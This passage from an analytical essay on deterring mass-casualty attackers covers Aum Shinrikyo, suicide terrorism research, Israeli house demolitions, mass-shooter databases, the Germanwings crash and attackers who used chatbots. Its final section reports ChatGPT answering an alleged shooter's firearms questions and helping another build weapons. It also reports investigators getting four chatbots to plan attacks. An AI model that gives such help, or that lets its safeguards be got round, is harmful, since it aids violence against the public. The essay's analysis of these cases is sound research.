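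- **Radical environmentalism.** A few people think that the rest of nature would be better off without humans. Kallenborn and Ackerman quote the Finnish activist Pentti Linkola, who said he would sacrifice himself without hesitating if millions of people would die.
- **Negative utilitarianism.** This is the moral view that only reducing suffering matters. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart objected that it seems to recommend painlessly destroying humanity, since nobody would be left to suffer.
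- **Personal grievance.** Torres thinks this class may have the most potential members. It includes some mass shooters, who may hate people in general and expect to die.

In 2023, Kallenborn and Ackerman found no violent group that had explicitly adopted negative utilitarianism. Two years later, a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. FJehn attributes the attack to efilism, a related view that bringing new life into the world is wrong.

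Attackers with the same motive can have different aims. *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (Torres, 2023) therefore adds a separate classification by aim: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilization, starting an apocalyptic war, or causing extinction. Deterrence has more leverage over attackers whose aims stop short of extinction. Ted Kaczynski, the American known as the Unabomber, wanted to end industrial society but expected people to live on without it, so he still cared about something in the future.

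Torres knows of no notable group that has wanted both to die and to kill everyone else. Thirty-nine members of the Heaven's Gate cult killed themselves in 1997 because they expected to board a spacecraft, but they attacked nobody. Other sects have wanted a cataclysm that they would survive. This counts against the idea that many organized groups cannot be deterred, but it is only weak evidence about individuals, whose wishes may go unnoticed.

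### Doubts about the argument

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a reply to Bostrom's similarly titled paper, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) questions whether small groups are becoming able to do more damage. He had not yet seen a data series showing such a trend for guns, bombs, germs, hacking or anything else. He quotes Anders Sandberg, who studies catastrophic risks and also found no strong trend. Sandberg estimates that nuclear weapons and the AK-47 rifle are about equally lethal per dollar, and that the heavier weapons need large support teams. A reader objected that people who steal weapons do not pay to build them.

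The lack of a trend is evidence that the danger is not yet near, but it does not refute an argument about a technology that nobody has invented. Hanson's second objection does not depend on the trend. He worries that extreme cases make bad policy, because a rare disaster that calls for more government has to be weighed against rare disasters that more government might cause.

Kallenborn and Ackerman consider it almost certain that at least a handful of the world's 8 billion people want to destroy humanity. But a lone individual would find it much harder to succeed than a group, and a group's members would need to share the motive. Few ideologies could persuade several capable people to work together towards extinction. Family loyalty and thrill-seeking draw people into ordinary terrorism, but would rarely be enough for this. They conclude that it is theoretically possible for terrorists to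 cause such a catastrophe, but extremely unlikely in the near to medium term. They add that future technology could lower the barriers considerably.

They also describe how a weak group could do enormous harm by sabotaging an effort to prevent some other disaster. If an asteroid were heading for Earth, for example, terrorists might disrupt the mission to deflect it. That would take much less skill than building a weapon, but it would work only if an asteroid was already on its way.

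A model by Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson, which FJehn summarises, supports the view that capability is the main obstacle. It treats a biological attack as a series of steps, each harder for an actor with fewer resources. At present, a few powerful actors pose more risk than many weak ones, because the weak ones seldom complete all the steps. Powerful actors are mostly governments and large institutions, which have a lot to lose if they are punished. Actors who have the means of mass destruction are therefore seldom indifferent to punishment today, but the technology in Bostrom's third premise would change that.

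In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects to treating the residual as a fixed list of people. He asks which experiences turn someone into a member, and thinks totalitarianism is an important one. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, an astrophysicist who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. He argues that limiting totalitarian movements and deradicalizing their victims and followers would shrink the group. He also warns that the intensive surveillance Bostrom considers as a defence could drift towards totalitarianism and so create more people who want to destroy the world.

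A character in a novel can illustrate how such a change might happen, but isn't evidence of how often it does. Making the group smaller also wouldn't help much against a technology that one person could use to kill everyone. Ćirković replies that it would at least gain time, and that some attacks may need a minimum number of participants. His proposal fits the situation Kallenborn and Ackerman describe, in which each would-be destroyer has very little chance of success.

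### Aum Shinrikyo: indifferent or hurried?

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult led by Asahara Shoko, is the usual example of a group that wanted to end the world. On 20 March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing thirteen people and injuring thousands. The cult had also sought biological and nuclear weapons, and Bostrom thinks it would probably have used them.

Asahara taught a version of *phowa*, a Tibetan Buddhist practice of guiding consciousness at death. His version let followers regard a murder as a favour to the victim. That belief could quiet a killer's conscience, which is part of k, without reducing the killer's fear of prison or execution.

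The cult took the idea of Armageddon from Christianity and expected it to be a Third World War. Torres reports that the survivors were to be people with great karma and those under the cult's protection. Kallenborn and Ackerman write that Asahara came to believe Aum must bring the catastrophe about, and that he would emerge from it as a new Christ. An article from the Irregular Warfare Initiative says the intended war was between the United States and the Soviet Union, which no longer existed by 1995.

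Mark Juergensmeyer, a scholar of religious violence, interviewed Aum members after the attack, some of them in prison. According to FJehn, he concluded that they expected outside powers to start the nuclear war and hoped to survive it, rebuild the world and hold power in Japan. Writers disagree about whether Aum meant to cause the war, but either way its members planned to survive it. They seem to have cared what happened to them but badly misjudged their prospects.

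Fear of the police helps explain the timing of the attack. In January 1995 a newspaper reported chemical traces of sarin near the cult's compound, and the cult destroyed much of its stock. At the end of February members abducted a man in Tokyo, who died in their custody. The police prepared to raid the cult's premises, and its leaders found out. Former members later testified that Asahara and his lieutenants discussed the subway attack two days beforehand as a way to disrupt the raid, and the courts accepted that motive. The police raided the compound on 22 March, two days after the attack.

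People who did not care about punishment would have had little reason to destroy evidence or try to stop a raid. The attackers fled, and Asahara hid in a concealed space in the compound until the police found him in May. The cult had much to lose, but it expected to lose it soon whether or not it attacked. The approaching raid lowered V in the deterrence inequality, while the attack seemed to offer a chance of delaying the police. Marginal deterrence, the restraint added by a penalty beyond those an actor already expects, was also weak. Members had murdered a lawyer and his family in 1989 and killed seven people with sarin in the city of Matsumoto in 1994, so some of them already faced the death penalty if caught.

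The raid explains the date of the attack better than it explains the weapons, which the cult had begun to seek years earlier. During those years the cult had good reason to think that a, the chance of being identified, was low. The police had not arrested any of its members for the lawyer's murder, and they first suspected a local resident of the Matsumoto attack. By the time detection became likely, the cult faced punishment for crimes it had already committed, and holding back from another would not undo them. The police could hardly have promised to leave the cult alone, but a surprise raid would have given its leaders no reason to rush the attack.

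## What suicide terrorism shows about indifference to death

Unlike Aum's members, who planned to outlive the catastrophe they expected, suicide attackers plan to die. Many people take this as proof that retaliation cannot deter them, since someone who kills himself to kill others has already accepted the worst a state could do to him. Two years after the attacks of 11 September 2001, National Review (2003) called this the conventional wisdom and said it was mostly wrong. The reasoning may hold for the person who carries the bomb, but it extends to suicide terrorism as a whole only if that person decides alone whether to attack and cares about nothing except his own life.

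### Pape's count of suicide attacks

In *The Strategic Logic of Suicide Terrorism*, the political scientist Robert Pape (2003) searched a database of world news for every attack from 1980 to 2001 in which the attacker killed himself, excluding those authorized by a state. He found 188: 31 in the 1980s, 104 in the 1990s, and 53 in 2000 and 2001. Suicide attacks became more frequent even though terrorism in general had declined since the late 1980s. Excluding 11 September, they killed an average of 13 people each, compared with fewer than one for terrorist incidents of all kinds.

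Of the 188 attacks, 179 (95 per cent) belonged to organized campaigns, which were clusters of attacks that one group or several allied groups justified by a stated political goal. Pape counted 16 campaigns arising from seven disputes and concluded that they sought territorial concessions, usually the withdrawal of a state's forces from land the group regarded as its homeland. Religious belief could not be the whole explanation, because the Tamil Tigers, separatists in Sri Lanka whose ideology was partly Marxist, carried out 75 attacks, more than any other group.

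The groups also started and stopped attacks for political reasons. Hamas, the Palestinian Islamist movement, held back in the spring and early summer of 1995 while negotiators discussed an Israeli withdrawal from West Bank towns. It attacked when its leaders decided Israel was stalling, and stopped after Israel sped up the withdrawal. One of those leaders, Mahmud al-Zahar, said Hamas had to calculate "the benefit and cost of continued armed operations", which is close to a statement of the deterrence inequality.

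Eleven campaigns had ended by December 2001, and in six of them the target state had made some concession, ranging from the release of a jailed Hamas leader to the complete withdrawal of American and French forces from Lebanon. Pape inferred that terrorists had learned that suicide attacks work, though he expected such attacks to win only modest concessions.

A bomber's death also makes the group's next threat more believable, because it suggests that later attackers will be just as hard to deter. The chemist in Conrad's novel gained the same advantage from his explosives. But Pape's account implies that the groups' leaders do worry about retaliation. Every campaign he found was against a democracy, partly, he argues, because the groups expected democracies to show some restraint. Kurdish militants used suicide attacks against Turkey but never against Iraq, whose government treated its Kurds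 far more brutally. If fear of retaliation explains the difference, the threat of it did deter suicide attacks in Iraq.

### The missing comparison

Ashworth, Clinton and colleagues (2008) objected in *Design, Inference, and the Strategic Logic of Suicide Terrorism* that Pape's data cannot show what causes suicide terrorism, because he collected only cases in which it occurred. To find out whether occupation makes suicide attacks more likely, a researcher has to compare how often terrorists use them with and without an occupation. Pape's data give only the share of suicide attacks that were responses to occupation.

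By the critics' count, 178 of the 188 suicide attacks aimed to end what the attackers saw as an occupation. Pape reported 4,155 terrorist attacks of all kinds in the same period, so 3,967 were not suicide attacks. His data do not show how many of those also aimed to end an occupation, so the table shows three possibilities.

| Share of the 3,967 non-suicide attacks that aimed to end an occupation | Use of suicide in attacks aimed at an occupation | Use of suicide in attacks with other aims |
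|---|---|---|
| 10% | 178 of 575 = 31% | 10 of 3,580 = 0.3% |
| 94.7% | 178 of 3,934 = 4.5% | 10 of 221 = 4.5% |
| 99% | 178 of 4,105 = 4.3% | 10 of 50 = 20% |

Occupation is associated with far more suicide attacks in the top row, no difference in the middle row and fewer attacks in the bottom row, but Pape would have collected the same 188 cases in all three. Ashworth and colleagues calculated that the difference between the rates with and without occupation could be anywhere from −95.7 to +94.4 percentage points.

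In *Methods and Findings in the Study of Suicide Terrorism*, Pape (2008) replied that he had studied every suicide attack, so concerns about sample bias hardly applied. He added that his later book examined what makes such campaigns more or less likely. In a letter to the University of Chicago student newspaper, he had argued that all 16 campaigns involved an occupation, which would happen less than once in 55,000 trials if each campaign had an even chance of involving one. He called occupation an apparently necessary but not sufficient condition for suicide terrorism.

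In a rejoinder, Ashworth and colleagues imagined a medical examiner who learns that all 16 people who died in a city last week had drunk beverage X. The examiner does the same coin-flip calculation and concludes that beverage X, which is water, is probably dangerous. They also pointed out that a researcher using Pape's method in 1986 would have thought that only Shia extremists carried out suicide attacks. The Tamil Tigers began carrying them out the next year. Occupation alone also cannot explain when such attacks begin. Israel had occupied the West Bank and Gaza since 1967, but the first Palestinian campaign on Pape's list dates from 1994.

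These criticisms weaken Pape's claim about occupation much more than his evidence about organization. The 95 per cent figure describes only suicide attacks, and Pape looked for all of them, so even without a comparison to other kinds of terrorism it is good evidence that nearly every suicide attacker of that period had the support of a group. That comparison is necessary, though, to test the idea that groups spare dictatorships because they fear the response. Wade and Reiter made one, and according to Ashworth and colleagues they found only lukewarm support for the claim that democracies suffer more suicide terrorism.

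### Attacks after 2001

Suicide attacks became much more common after Pape's data ended. In Iraq, suicide bombers killed thousands of people after the American invasion of 2003. Many were Iraqi Shia civilians, and killing them is hard to explain as an attempt to make foreign troops leave. In Pakistan, Ashworth and colleagues counted 50 suicide attacks in the five years from July 2003, using the Global Terrorism Database. Pakistan was not a democracy when the attacks began, and no foreign democracy occupied it.

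Terrorism scholar Assaf Moghadam argued that Pape's explanation fits local campaigns better than it fits the transnational attacks of al-Qaeda and the groups it inspired. These attackers often strike in places they could not call occupied, for an ideology with followers in many countries. The men who bombed the London transport system in July 2005, for example, had grown up in Britain.

Pape replies that a perceived occupation can be enough. A passage from his reply, quoted in Good Authority's *Reassessing the Reassessment of the Logic of Suicide Terrorism*, cites al-Qaeda's conviction that the governments of the Arabian peninsula amounted to an American occupation. Ashworth and colleagues responded that if the definition is that broad, his list of occupations should also have included Germany, Japan and South Korea, where American troops had been stationed for decades without provoking suicide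 attacks.

This dispute affects how much a state can threaten. A group that fights for a homeland can lose its supporters, property and political future there. A network that recruits in many countries has less to lose, but it still needs financiers and hosts, whom a state may be able to deter.

### The bomber and the people who send him

In an organized attack, other people recruit and equip the bomber, choose the target and send him to it. They expect to survive, so the terms of the deterrence inequality have different values for them. For the leaders, the bomber's death is the loss of one loyal member, which is part of k, what they give up to make the attempt. Their C, the loss from retaliation, includes their own death or imprisonment and the destruction of their movement. A threat of retaliation may therefore influence the leaders even if it has no effect on the bomber.

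The people who give the orders may also be easy to reach. *Counter-Suicide-Terrorism* (Benmelech, Berrebi and Klor, 2015) covers 150 Palestinian suicide attackers from the second intifada, the uprising of 2000 to 2005. The researchers knew where the local commander lived for 114 of the attackers, and in 103 of those cases, commander and attacker came from the same district.

But a leader with something to lose may still not give way. The same study found that Israel's targeted killings had no clear effect on the number of suicide attackers. Pape's list includes a 1996 campaign of four Hamas attacks in retaliation for an Israeli assassination. Leaders may have accepted the risk of death long ago, or may expect the killing of a commander to bring in recruits.

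Organizations also choose whom to send and where. In an earlier article, Benmelech and colleagues found that economic conditions in the Palestinian territories were correlated with who became a suicide attacker and which targets they attacked. They suggest that poor economic conditions lead more able and better-educated people to join terrorist groups, which can then send them on more complex missions. A group that assigns its recruits this carefully is also likely to notice when a mission is no longer worth losing them.

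### Why groups use suicide attacks against well-defended targets

Suicide attacks are rare in civil wars, even though many people in those wars are willing to risk death. Berman and Laitin (2008), in *Religion, Terrorism and Public Goods*, explain this by how hard the targets are. They call a target hard if attackers are unlikely to destroy it and escape. An ordinary attack on a hard target will probably fail, and the police can use what a captured attacker knows to find the rest of the group. In a suicide attack, the group is certain to lose a member, but the attack is more likely to succeed and usually leaves nobody to question.

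In the following illustrative example, the group values success at 100, a capture at −100, and the certain loss of a member at −40.

| Target | Ordinary attack | Suicide attack | Better for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly defended | 0.8 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 70 | 0.8 × 100 − 40 = 40 | Ordinary attack |
| Well defended | 0.2 × 100 − 0.7 × 100 = −50 | 0.6 × 100 − 40 = 20 | Suicide attack |

If the group did not mind what the police learned from prisoners, the ordinary attack on the well-defended target would be worth 20, the same as the suicide attack. Fear of exposure makes the suicide attack clearly better. A group may therefore send people to die because its leaders are afraid of punishment. Leaders rarely hide the group's responsibility, and groups openly claimed most of the attacks in Pape's data, but they want to conceal who the other members are and where they live.

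Berman and Laitin found that groups in Israel, the Palestinian territories and Lebanon used suicide attacks against better-defended targets. A later study, *Suicide Attacks and Hard Targets*, tested the idea on much larger datasets, with between 22,000 and 170,000 terrorist attacks from 1970 to 2016, depending on the test. It found that suicide attacks were more common and more often successful against hard targets, and that this held for both domestic and foreign military targets. The data include non-suicide attacks, which allows a comparison that Pape's study lacked.

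Better defences can therefore change a group's method without stopping its attacks. In the example, defending the target reduces the group's best result from 70 to 20, which is still better than doing nothing. The defender would have to bring the suicide attack's chance of success below 40 per cent before it was not worth attempting. Pape also thought the most promising policy was to invest in border defences and other protection at home, so that terrorists would be less confident that they could carry out such attacks.

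A plot against a hard target can also fail because one member informs on the others. Berman and Laitin think this is why religious groups that run clinics, schools and welfare services are so dangerous when they turn to violence. Such groups demand sacrifices that people with good prospects elsewhere are unwilling to make, and they give members help that they would lose by leaving. Hamas and the Lebanese group Hezbollah offered these services and were deadlier than Palestinian Islamic Jihad, which had a similar theology about armed struggle but offered few. Three groups are too few to prove much, but if the explanation is right, a government that provides good services of its own can make members less dependent on the group, which raises V, the value of refraining.

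### Whether the bombers wanted to die

A suicide bomber may still care about something that can be threatened, depending partly on why he is willing to die. The criminologist Adam Lankford argues that many suicide attackers were suicidal in the ordinary sense. He says they were depressed, ashamed or in despair, and that terrorism offered them a death their community would honour, whereas it would have condemned an ordinary suicide.

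It is difficult to diagnose attackers after their deaths because much of the evidence consists of farewell messages, press reports and what relatives remember or are willing to tell. Many people suffer a bereavement or a personal crisis without becoming bombers, so finding one in an attacker's past does not show that he wanted to die. A collection of striking cases also cannot show how common it is for attackers to want to die, for much the same reason that Pape's data could not measure the effect of occupation.

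The psychologist Ariel Merari avoided some of these problems by interviewing Palestinians whose suicide attacks had failed, along with their families. According to Berman and Laitin, he found all the attackers psychologically healthy, and none gave religion or rewards in the afterlife as the main motive. Merari later reported signs of depression and suicidal tendencies in some failed bombers, which supports part of Lankford's case. Neither finding is conclusive, because people whose attacks failed may differ from those who died, and prison can cause depression.

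A bomber who is willing to die is not necessarily indifferent to every punishment. If he is suicidal, threatening to kill him is useless and may even attract him, but he may dread surviving a failed attack and spending decades in prison. If he is mentally healthy and sees his death as a sacrifice for other people, a threat to those people may deter him.

### House demolitions and the bomber's family

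Groups and their supporters often give money to the families of suicide attackers, which suggests they think recruits care what happens to their relatives. The Israeli army acted on the same assumption when it demolished the homes of attackers and of other people it held responsible for attacks. It destroyed 628 homes as punishment between October 2001 and the end of 2005. It also carried out what Benmelech and colleagues call precautionary demolitions, destroying houses because of where they stood, for example near the Egyptian border or a road settlers used, and not because of anything the residents had done.

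The researchers matched the date and place of each demolition with the home districts of the 150 suicide attackers. They compared each district with itself over time, so that permanent differences between districts would not distort the result, and adjusted for yearly changes in the level of violence. Each additional punitive demolition reduced the expected number of suicide attackers from that district in the following month by about 6 per cent. A rise of one standard deviation, about two houses, reduced it by 11.7 per cent. The effect shrank towards zero over the next few months, and demolitions in neighbouring districts had no significant effect.

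This is a small benefit for so much destruction. An average district produced about 0.15 suicide attackers a month. At that rate, the army would have had to demolish about 110 houses, home to roughly 700 people, to reduce the number of attackers by one. It would have taken fewer demolitions in the more violent districts, where the army carried out more of them.

Arrests and raids that accompanied the demolitions could also explain the fall. The researchers therefore left out houses the army had demolished in direct retaliation within a month of an attack, and the estimate barely changed. But if the threat to families was what deterred people, its effect should have lasted longer and reached further, because the policy applied in every district. The researchers suggest that attackers may be short-sighted. They also mention that people who pass a ruined house every day may feel humiliated,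 and that the humiliation may make them passive.

Another possible explanation is that the threat works on the relatives. A parent who may lose a home has a reason to intervene even when the bomber no longer cares about anything. Israeli officials described families who contacted the army to stop an attack and save their homes. Udi Shani, a general who led a commission on the policy, told The New Republic that most of the military and security professionals supported demolitions because they had seen families turn in would-be attackers.

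Precautionary demolitions appeared to have the opposite effect. Each one raised the expected number of suicide attackers by about 5 per cent, and an increase of one standard deviation, about eight houses, raised it by 48.7 per cent. The deterrence inequality gives a plausible reason. A family whose house is demolished because of its location would have lost it even if every member had refrained from violence, so the demolition adds nothing to C. It lowers V, and it may raise B by making someone want revenge.

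The evidence for this result is weaker, however. The result is statistically significant only when the researchers leave out Rafah, a town on the Egyptian border where the army destroyed 619 houses in 2004, more than half of the precautionary demolitions in the data. The data also cover only 2004 and 2005, when there were 28 suicide attackers in all. Curfews, which restrict people regardless of what they have done, were also followed by more suicide attackers. Benmelech and colleagues concluded that political causes matter more than military measures in starting and ending campaigns of suicide terrorism.

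### The objection to punishing relatives

When Israel demolishes a suicide bomber's house, the bomber is already dead and other people lose their home. Human rights organizations argued before Israel's Supreme Court that punitive demolition is a war crime because it punishes innocent people for what others did. The Fourth Geneva Convention, which protects civilians in wartime, forbids an occupying power to destroy property unless military operations make it absolutely necessary. Israeli officials say the demolitions fall within this exception, and the court repeatedly declined to interfere with the army's judgement.

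The moral objection to demolitions does not depend on whether they deter attacks. A state could probably deter some bombers by threatening to imprison their children, but this would still be wrong. Shani's commission opposed the demolitions partly on moral grounds, though it had not found that they failed to deter.

Punishing relatives can also weaken assurance, the promise that people who refrain will be safe. Parents lose their home whether they helped with a plot or knew nothing of it. If the army would demolish the house even after a family raised the alarm, the threat of demolition would give the family no reason to raise it. A state that wants families to come forward could protect those who do and promise their relative a fair trial. This approach also relies on family loyalty, but it leaves no one homeless.

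## Lone attackers who expect to die

Most suicide bombers act for commanders who hope to survive and whom a state can threaten, but a lone attacker has no commander. Many lone attackers also make no demand that a government could grant or refuse, so it cannot bargain with them. A state may have some influence over an attacker through relatives, as states seem to have had with Palestinian bombers, but not if the attacker begins by killing those relatives.

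Many lone attackers also do not plan to survive. Even if they dread prison, the threat of it deters them less because they may not live to be arrested. In the example from the first section, the expected punishment was 72 and the attacker refrained. Suppose the attacker dreads prison just as much but expects a 90 per cent chance of dying during the attack, and does not count death as a loss. The expected punishment falls to about 7, the left side of the deterrence inequality becomes 50 − 7 − 5 = +38, and the attacker goes ahead.

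### How many mass shooters die

Much of the evidence comes from the United States, where the criminologists Jillian Peterson and James Densley run a research centre called the Violence Project. *The Violence Project Database of Mass Shootings in the United States, 1966–2019* (Peterson and Densley, 2019) includes a shooting only if the attacker murdered at least four people with firearms, some of them in public. It excludes shootings that arose from another crime, such as a robbery.

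By that definition, 172 people committed mass shootings between 1966 and 2019. According to the National Institute of Justice's *Public Mass Shootings* (2022), 38.4 per cent of them killed themselves at the scene and police killed another 20.3 per cent. *Pre-Attack Communications and Behaviors of Mass Public Shooters (PACB-MPS) Database Codebook* (Schildkraut, Martaindale and Greene-Colozzi, 2026) gives similar figures for 175 shooters: about 35 per cent killed themselves, police killed 20 per cent, and only ten surrendered. *Introducing Sharing Information to Stop Mass Shootings (SISMS)* appears to describe the same 175 people, but it covers only attacks with documented warning signs, so it may miss the more impulsive attackers.

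Some of the attackers whom police killed may have wanted to be shot. *Trends and Recommendations Mass Public Shootings* (2026), from the American research organization CNA, describes all of the 20 per cent killed by police as having provoked a lethal response. However, the codebook records only that police killed them, and some may have hoped to escape.

Many attackers live to face a court. The Violence Project's *Research Database* lists 202 shootings up to August 2025. In the latest 25, which go back to March 2021, eleven attackers died at the scene, two fled and later killed themselves, and twelve ended up in custody. Four of those twelve had been suicidal at some point before the shooting, so survival does not prove that an attacker feared death.

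### How the researchers coded "suicidal"

*A Multi-Level, Multi-Method Investigation of the Psycho-Social Life Histories of Mass Shooters* (Peterson, 2021) reports that 30 per cent of its 172 shooters were suicidal before the attack and a further 39 per cent during it. Among attackers at schools, 92 per cent were suicidal, as were all of those at colleges and universities. The Violence Project's website now says that 69 per cent had a history of suicidal thoughts or attempts. That figure appears to be the sum of 30 and 39, although only the 30 per cent were reported as suicidal before the attack. CNA (2024) describes a similar figure more accurately, reporting that 70 per cent of 197 shooters either had a history of being suicidal or intended to die in the attack.

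The researchers used public sources such as diaries, suicide notes, court records and news reports. Two people investigated each case independently, and Peterson and Densley settled the disagreements, though they call any such coding subjective. If an attacker left no note, a coder may have little evidence beyond how the attack ended.

The online records also look inconsistent. Seven of the latest 25 attackers killed themselves, but four of those seven are listed as having "no evidence" of suicidality. The Violence Project's *Methodology* explains that this phrase means the researchers looked and found nothing, which does not rule suicidality out. The 30 per cent is therefore a more reliable estimate of how many attackers wanted to die beforehand, though it is probably too low because many people hide such thoughts.

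Peterson also wrote to all 31 convicted mass shooters then in American prisons and interviewed five. All five had become actively suicidal during a personal crisis before the shooting, and one said he had hoped to die. Five volunteers cannot represent all mass shooters, especially those who died.

Like Pape's list of suicide attacks, the database cannot show what causes the attacks, because it has no comparison group. Peterson and Densley point out that millions of people share the attackers' troubles and never shoot anyone. *Examining differences between mass, multiple, and single-victim homicides to inform prevention* compared killers using American records of violent deaths, and found that those who committed mass homicide were more often suicidal at the time than those who killed fewer people.

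A database of attacks also leaves out anyone deterred by the threat of punishment. Suppose that 1,100 people consider a mass shooting and 100 of them are suicidal. If punishment deters none of the suicidal people and 95.5 per cent of the others, 100 suicidal attackers and 45 others remain, so 69 per cent of the attackers are suicidal. The same percentage could appear if punishment deterred nobody and despair was a common cause of these attacks. The percentage describes only the people who attacked, so it cannot be used to work out how many others the threat deterred.

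Attackers who want to die may also do more harm. *The blood currency of suicidal mass shooters* (Vuong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) analysed 194 shooters from the Violence Project's database. Suicidal shooters killed about two more people on average than the others, and those who also died at the scene killed about four more. Someone with no plan to escape can keep shooting until somebody stops him. But causation may partly run the other way, because a longer attack kills more people and gives police more time to arrive and shoot the attacker.

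### Armed guards and severe penalties

An armed guard at a school might deter an attacker by making the attack likely to fail or the attacker likely to die. A student who wants to die will not mind the likelihood of being killed and may even welcome it.

Peterson, Densley and Erickson (2021), in *Presence of Armed School Officials and Fatal and Nonfatal Gunshot Injuries*, examined 133 shootings and attempted shootings at American schools between 1980 and 2019. An armed guard was present in about 24 per cent of them. After adjusting for the type of school, its location, the weapons and other factors, they found no significant difference in injuries. The death rate was nearly three times as high where there was a guard (95 per cent confidence interval 1.43 to 6.13).

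These figures do not show that guards cause deaths or that they fail to deter. Schools that expected trouble may have been more likely to hire guards. The researchers also acknowledge that they could not count attacks that never happened. If guards deterred the less determined attackers, the remaining attacks would be the worst, and guarded schools would have a high death rate even though guards had prevented some shootings. *Protocol for a nationwide case-control study of firearm violence prevention tactics* calls the effect of school security measures on shootings largely untested. A case-control study could help by comparing schools that had shootings with schools that did not.

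The evidence on severe penalties is indirect. A harsher sentence can influence only people who think they may survive to serve it, and attackers who died at the scene may not have expected to survive. Peterson thinks that prosecuting people for threatening violence may make an attack more likely by deepening their grievance and their crisis. Peterson bases this view on attackers' life histories and did not test it by comparing threats that led to charges with threats that did not. The Violence Project's *School Safety* advises treating a threat as a sign that a student needs help. However, an arrest can also prevent an attack by confining the person who made the threat.

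Publicity may matter more to some of these attackers than prison. According to the Violence Project, 26 per cent left a manifesto, video or other material for people to find. They cared about publicity that would outlast them, and other people can withhold it. Peterson suggests that news organizations avoid naming attackers or showing their photographs. In the deterrence inequality, that would reduce B, the value of success, which is useful when C, the loss from retaliation, is close to zero.

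### The Germanwings crash

On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 waited until he was alone in the cockpit, locked the door and crashed the aircraft into the French Alps. His job gave him control of the aircraft, so he needed no weapon or accomplice. He killed himself and 149 other people, more than twice as many as died in the deadliest shooting in the Violence Project's data. French investigators concluded that he had planned the crash as a suicide, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *FSF Statement on Germanwings Accident Report* (2016).

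The aviation authorities knew that the Germanwings co-pilot had once been ill. BEA's *Accident to the Airbus A320-211, registered D-AIPX and operated by Germanwings*, a summary by the French air accident investigators, describes a severe depressive episode that lasted from August 2008 to July 2009. He kept his medical certificate under a waiver that would become invalid if he relapsed. According to Flying's *Germanwings Final Report Released*, private doctors knew about his later illness but did not tell the authorities, partly because the rules on medical confidentiality were unclear. He also hid it, for fear of losing his licence.

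The threat of losing his licence deterred him from reporting his illness. A rule that ends the career of any pilot who admits to a relapse gives sick pilots a reason to hide it, and screening then depends on doctors who may also feel bound not to disclose it. The investigators' eleven recommendations included better evaluation of pilots' mental health and more support for pilots. If pilots can admit to an illness without losing their careers, V, the value of refraining, is higher.

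Defences against outsiders can also help an insider. Airlines had strengthened cockpit doors after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to keep hijackers out, and on this flight the door kept out the captain. Schools face a similar problem because most school attackers are current or former students who know the security procedures.

### Nihilistic violent extremism

In 2025, American federal investigators began using the label "nihilistic violent extremism" in criminal cases. The FBI's definition requires goals that come from hatred of society at large and a desire for its collapse. Zacharias Pieri, a researcher quoted by PolitiFact, says these offenders may have no clear objective, unlike extremists who want to change a particular policy.

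The label "nihilistic violent extremism" covers a wide range of conduct. Clifford (2026), in *‘Nihilistic Violent Extremism’ Isn’t a Thing*, discusses its use for people who try to persuade others online to kill themselves or to produce child sexual abuse material. Ware (2025), in *A Terrorism of Vengeance*, argues that it also fits many school shootings, and that the usual division into left-wing and right-wing terrorism misses such attacks. A preliminary review of federal cases, quoted in a Just Security article, found more than two dozen arrests in recent years that would fit the category.

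Clifford thinks the term is too vague to be useful. Another article in Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, objects to each part of the definition. White supremacists and jihadists can also be said to hate society at large, and many extremists want society to collapse because they hope to build their own political order afterwards. Some critics suspected the label was politically motivated, since it could draw attention away from white supremacism. The article that quotes the review of arrests calls this criticism overstated, because FBI officials had struggled for years to classify such cases.

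The main problem with using "nihilistic violent extremism" as a category for studying deterrence is that it groups people by their hatred of society rather than by what they fear losing. Someone who coerces children online and wants to continue has good reason to fear arrest, while a school shooter who expects to die has much less. Both can fall under this label, so the number of arrests for nihilistic violent extremism is a poor guide to how many people cannot be deterred.

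### Attackers who consulted chatbots

Several attackers who expected to die, or had at least thought about suicide, consulted AI chatbots beforehand. On 1 January 2025, a soldier shot himself in a vehicle that exploded outside a hotel in Las Vegas. Police said he had used ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, in his planning. That May, the man who bombed the fertility clinic in Palm Springs died in the explosion, and investigators said he had used an AI chat program to look up information about explosives. Both explosions injured people, but only the attackers died.

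Much more is publicly known about the shooting at Florida State University on 17 April 2025, which killed two people. Police captured a 20-year-old student, who has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors are seeking the death penalty. Mother Jones' *Inside a mass shooter’s harrowing history with ChatGPT* (2026) draws on more than 6,600 messages he sent to ChatGPT over a year. Dozens of the conversations revealed loneliness, grievance, an interest in extremist violence or thoughts of suicide. ChatGPT directed him to crisis lines, but on the morning of the attack it also answered his questions about firearms and mass shootings. According to Florida Phoenix's *Alleged FSU shooter consulted ChatGPT on when to attack* (2026), he had asked how Florida treats school shooters and how the country would react to a shooting at the university. If he is guilty, he had thought about both punishment and publicity,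 and the prospect of punishment did not stop him.

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and brother, then six people at a school, and then herself. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026) describes her repeated conversations with ChatGPT about firearms over the previous eight months, and others about explosives and suicide. OpenAI had closed one of her accounts in June 2025 because of scenarios involving gun violence. Some employees urged the company to alert the authorities, but it decided not to. She used a second account, which OpenAI says it found only after the shooting.

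The chat logs show what the two users asked and what ChatGPT answered, but they do not show that the answers made either attack possible or more deadly. Each user might have found the information elsewhere or gone ahead without it. So many people now use chatbots that some attackers would do so even if the chatbots were no help. Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April 2026, but opening an investigation does not establish wrongdoing, and the company denies the allegations. Much of what the public knows about the Tumbler Ridge conversations comes from journalists rather than from a court.

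Safeguards on chatbots can fail. Meyer (2026), in *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks*, reports that federal investigators posing as ordinary users got four widely used chatbots to help plan attacks. Nobody carried out the plans, so the test does not show how much the chatbots would have helped a real attacker.

### Would such attackers use AI to kill far more people?

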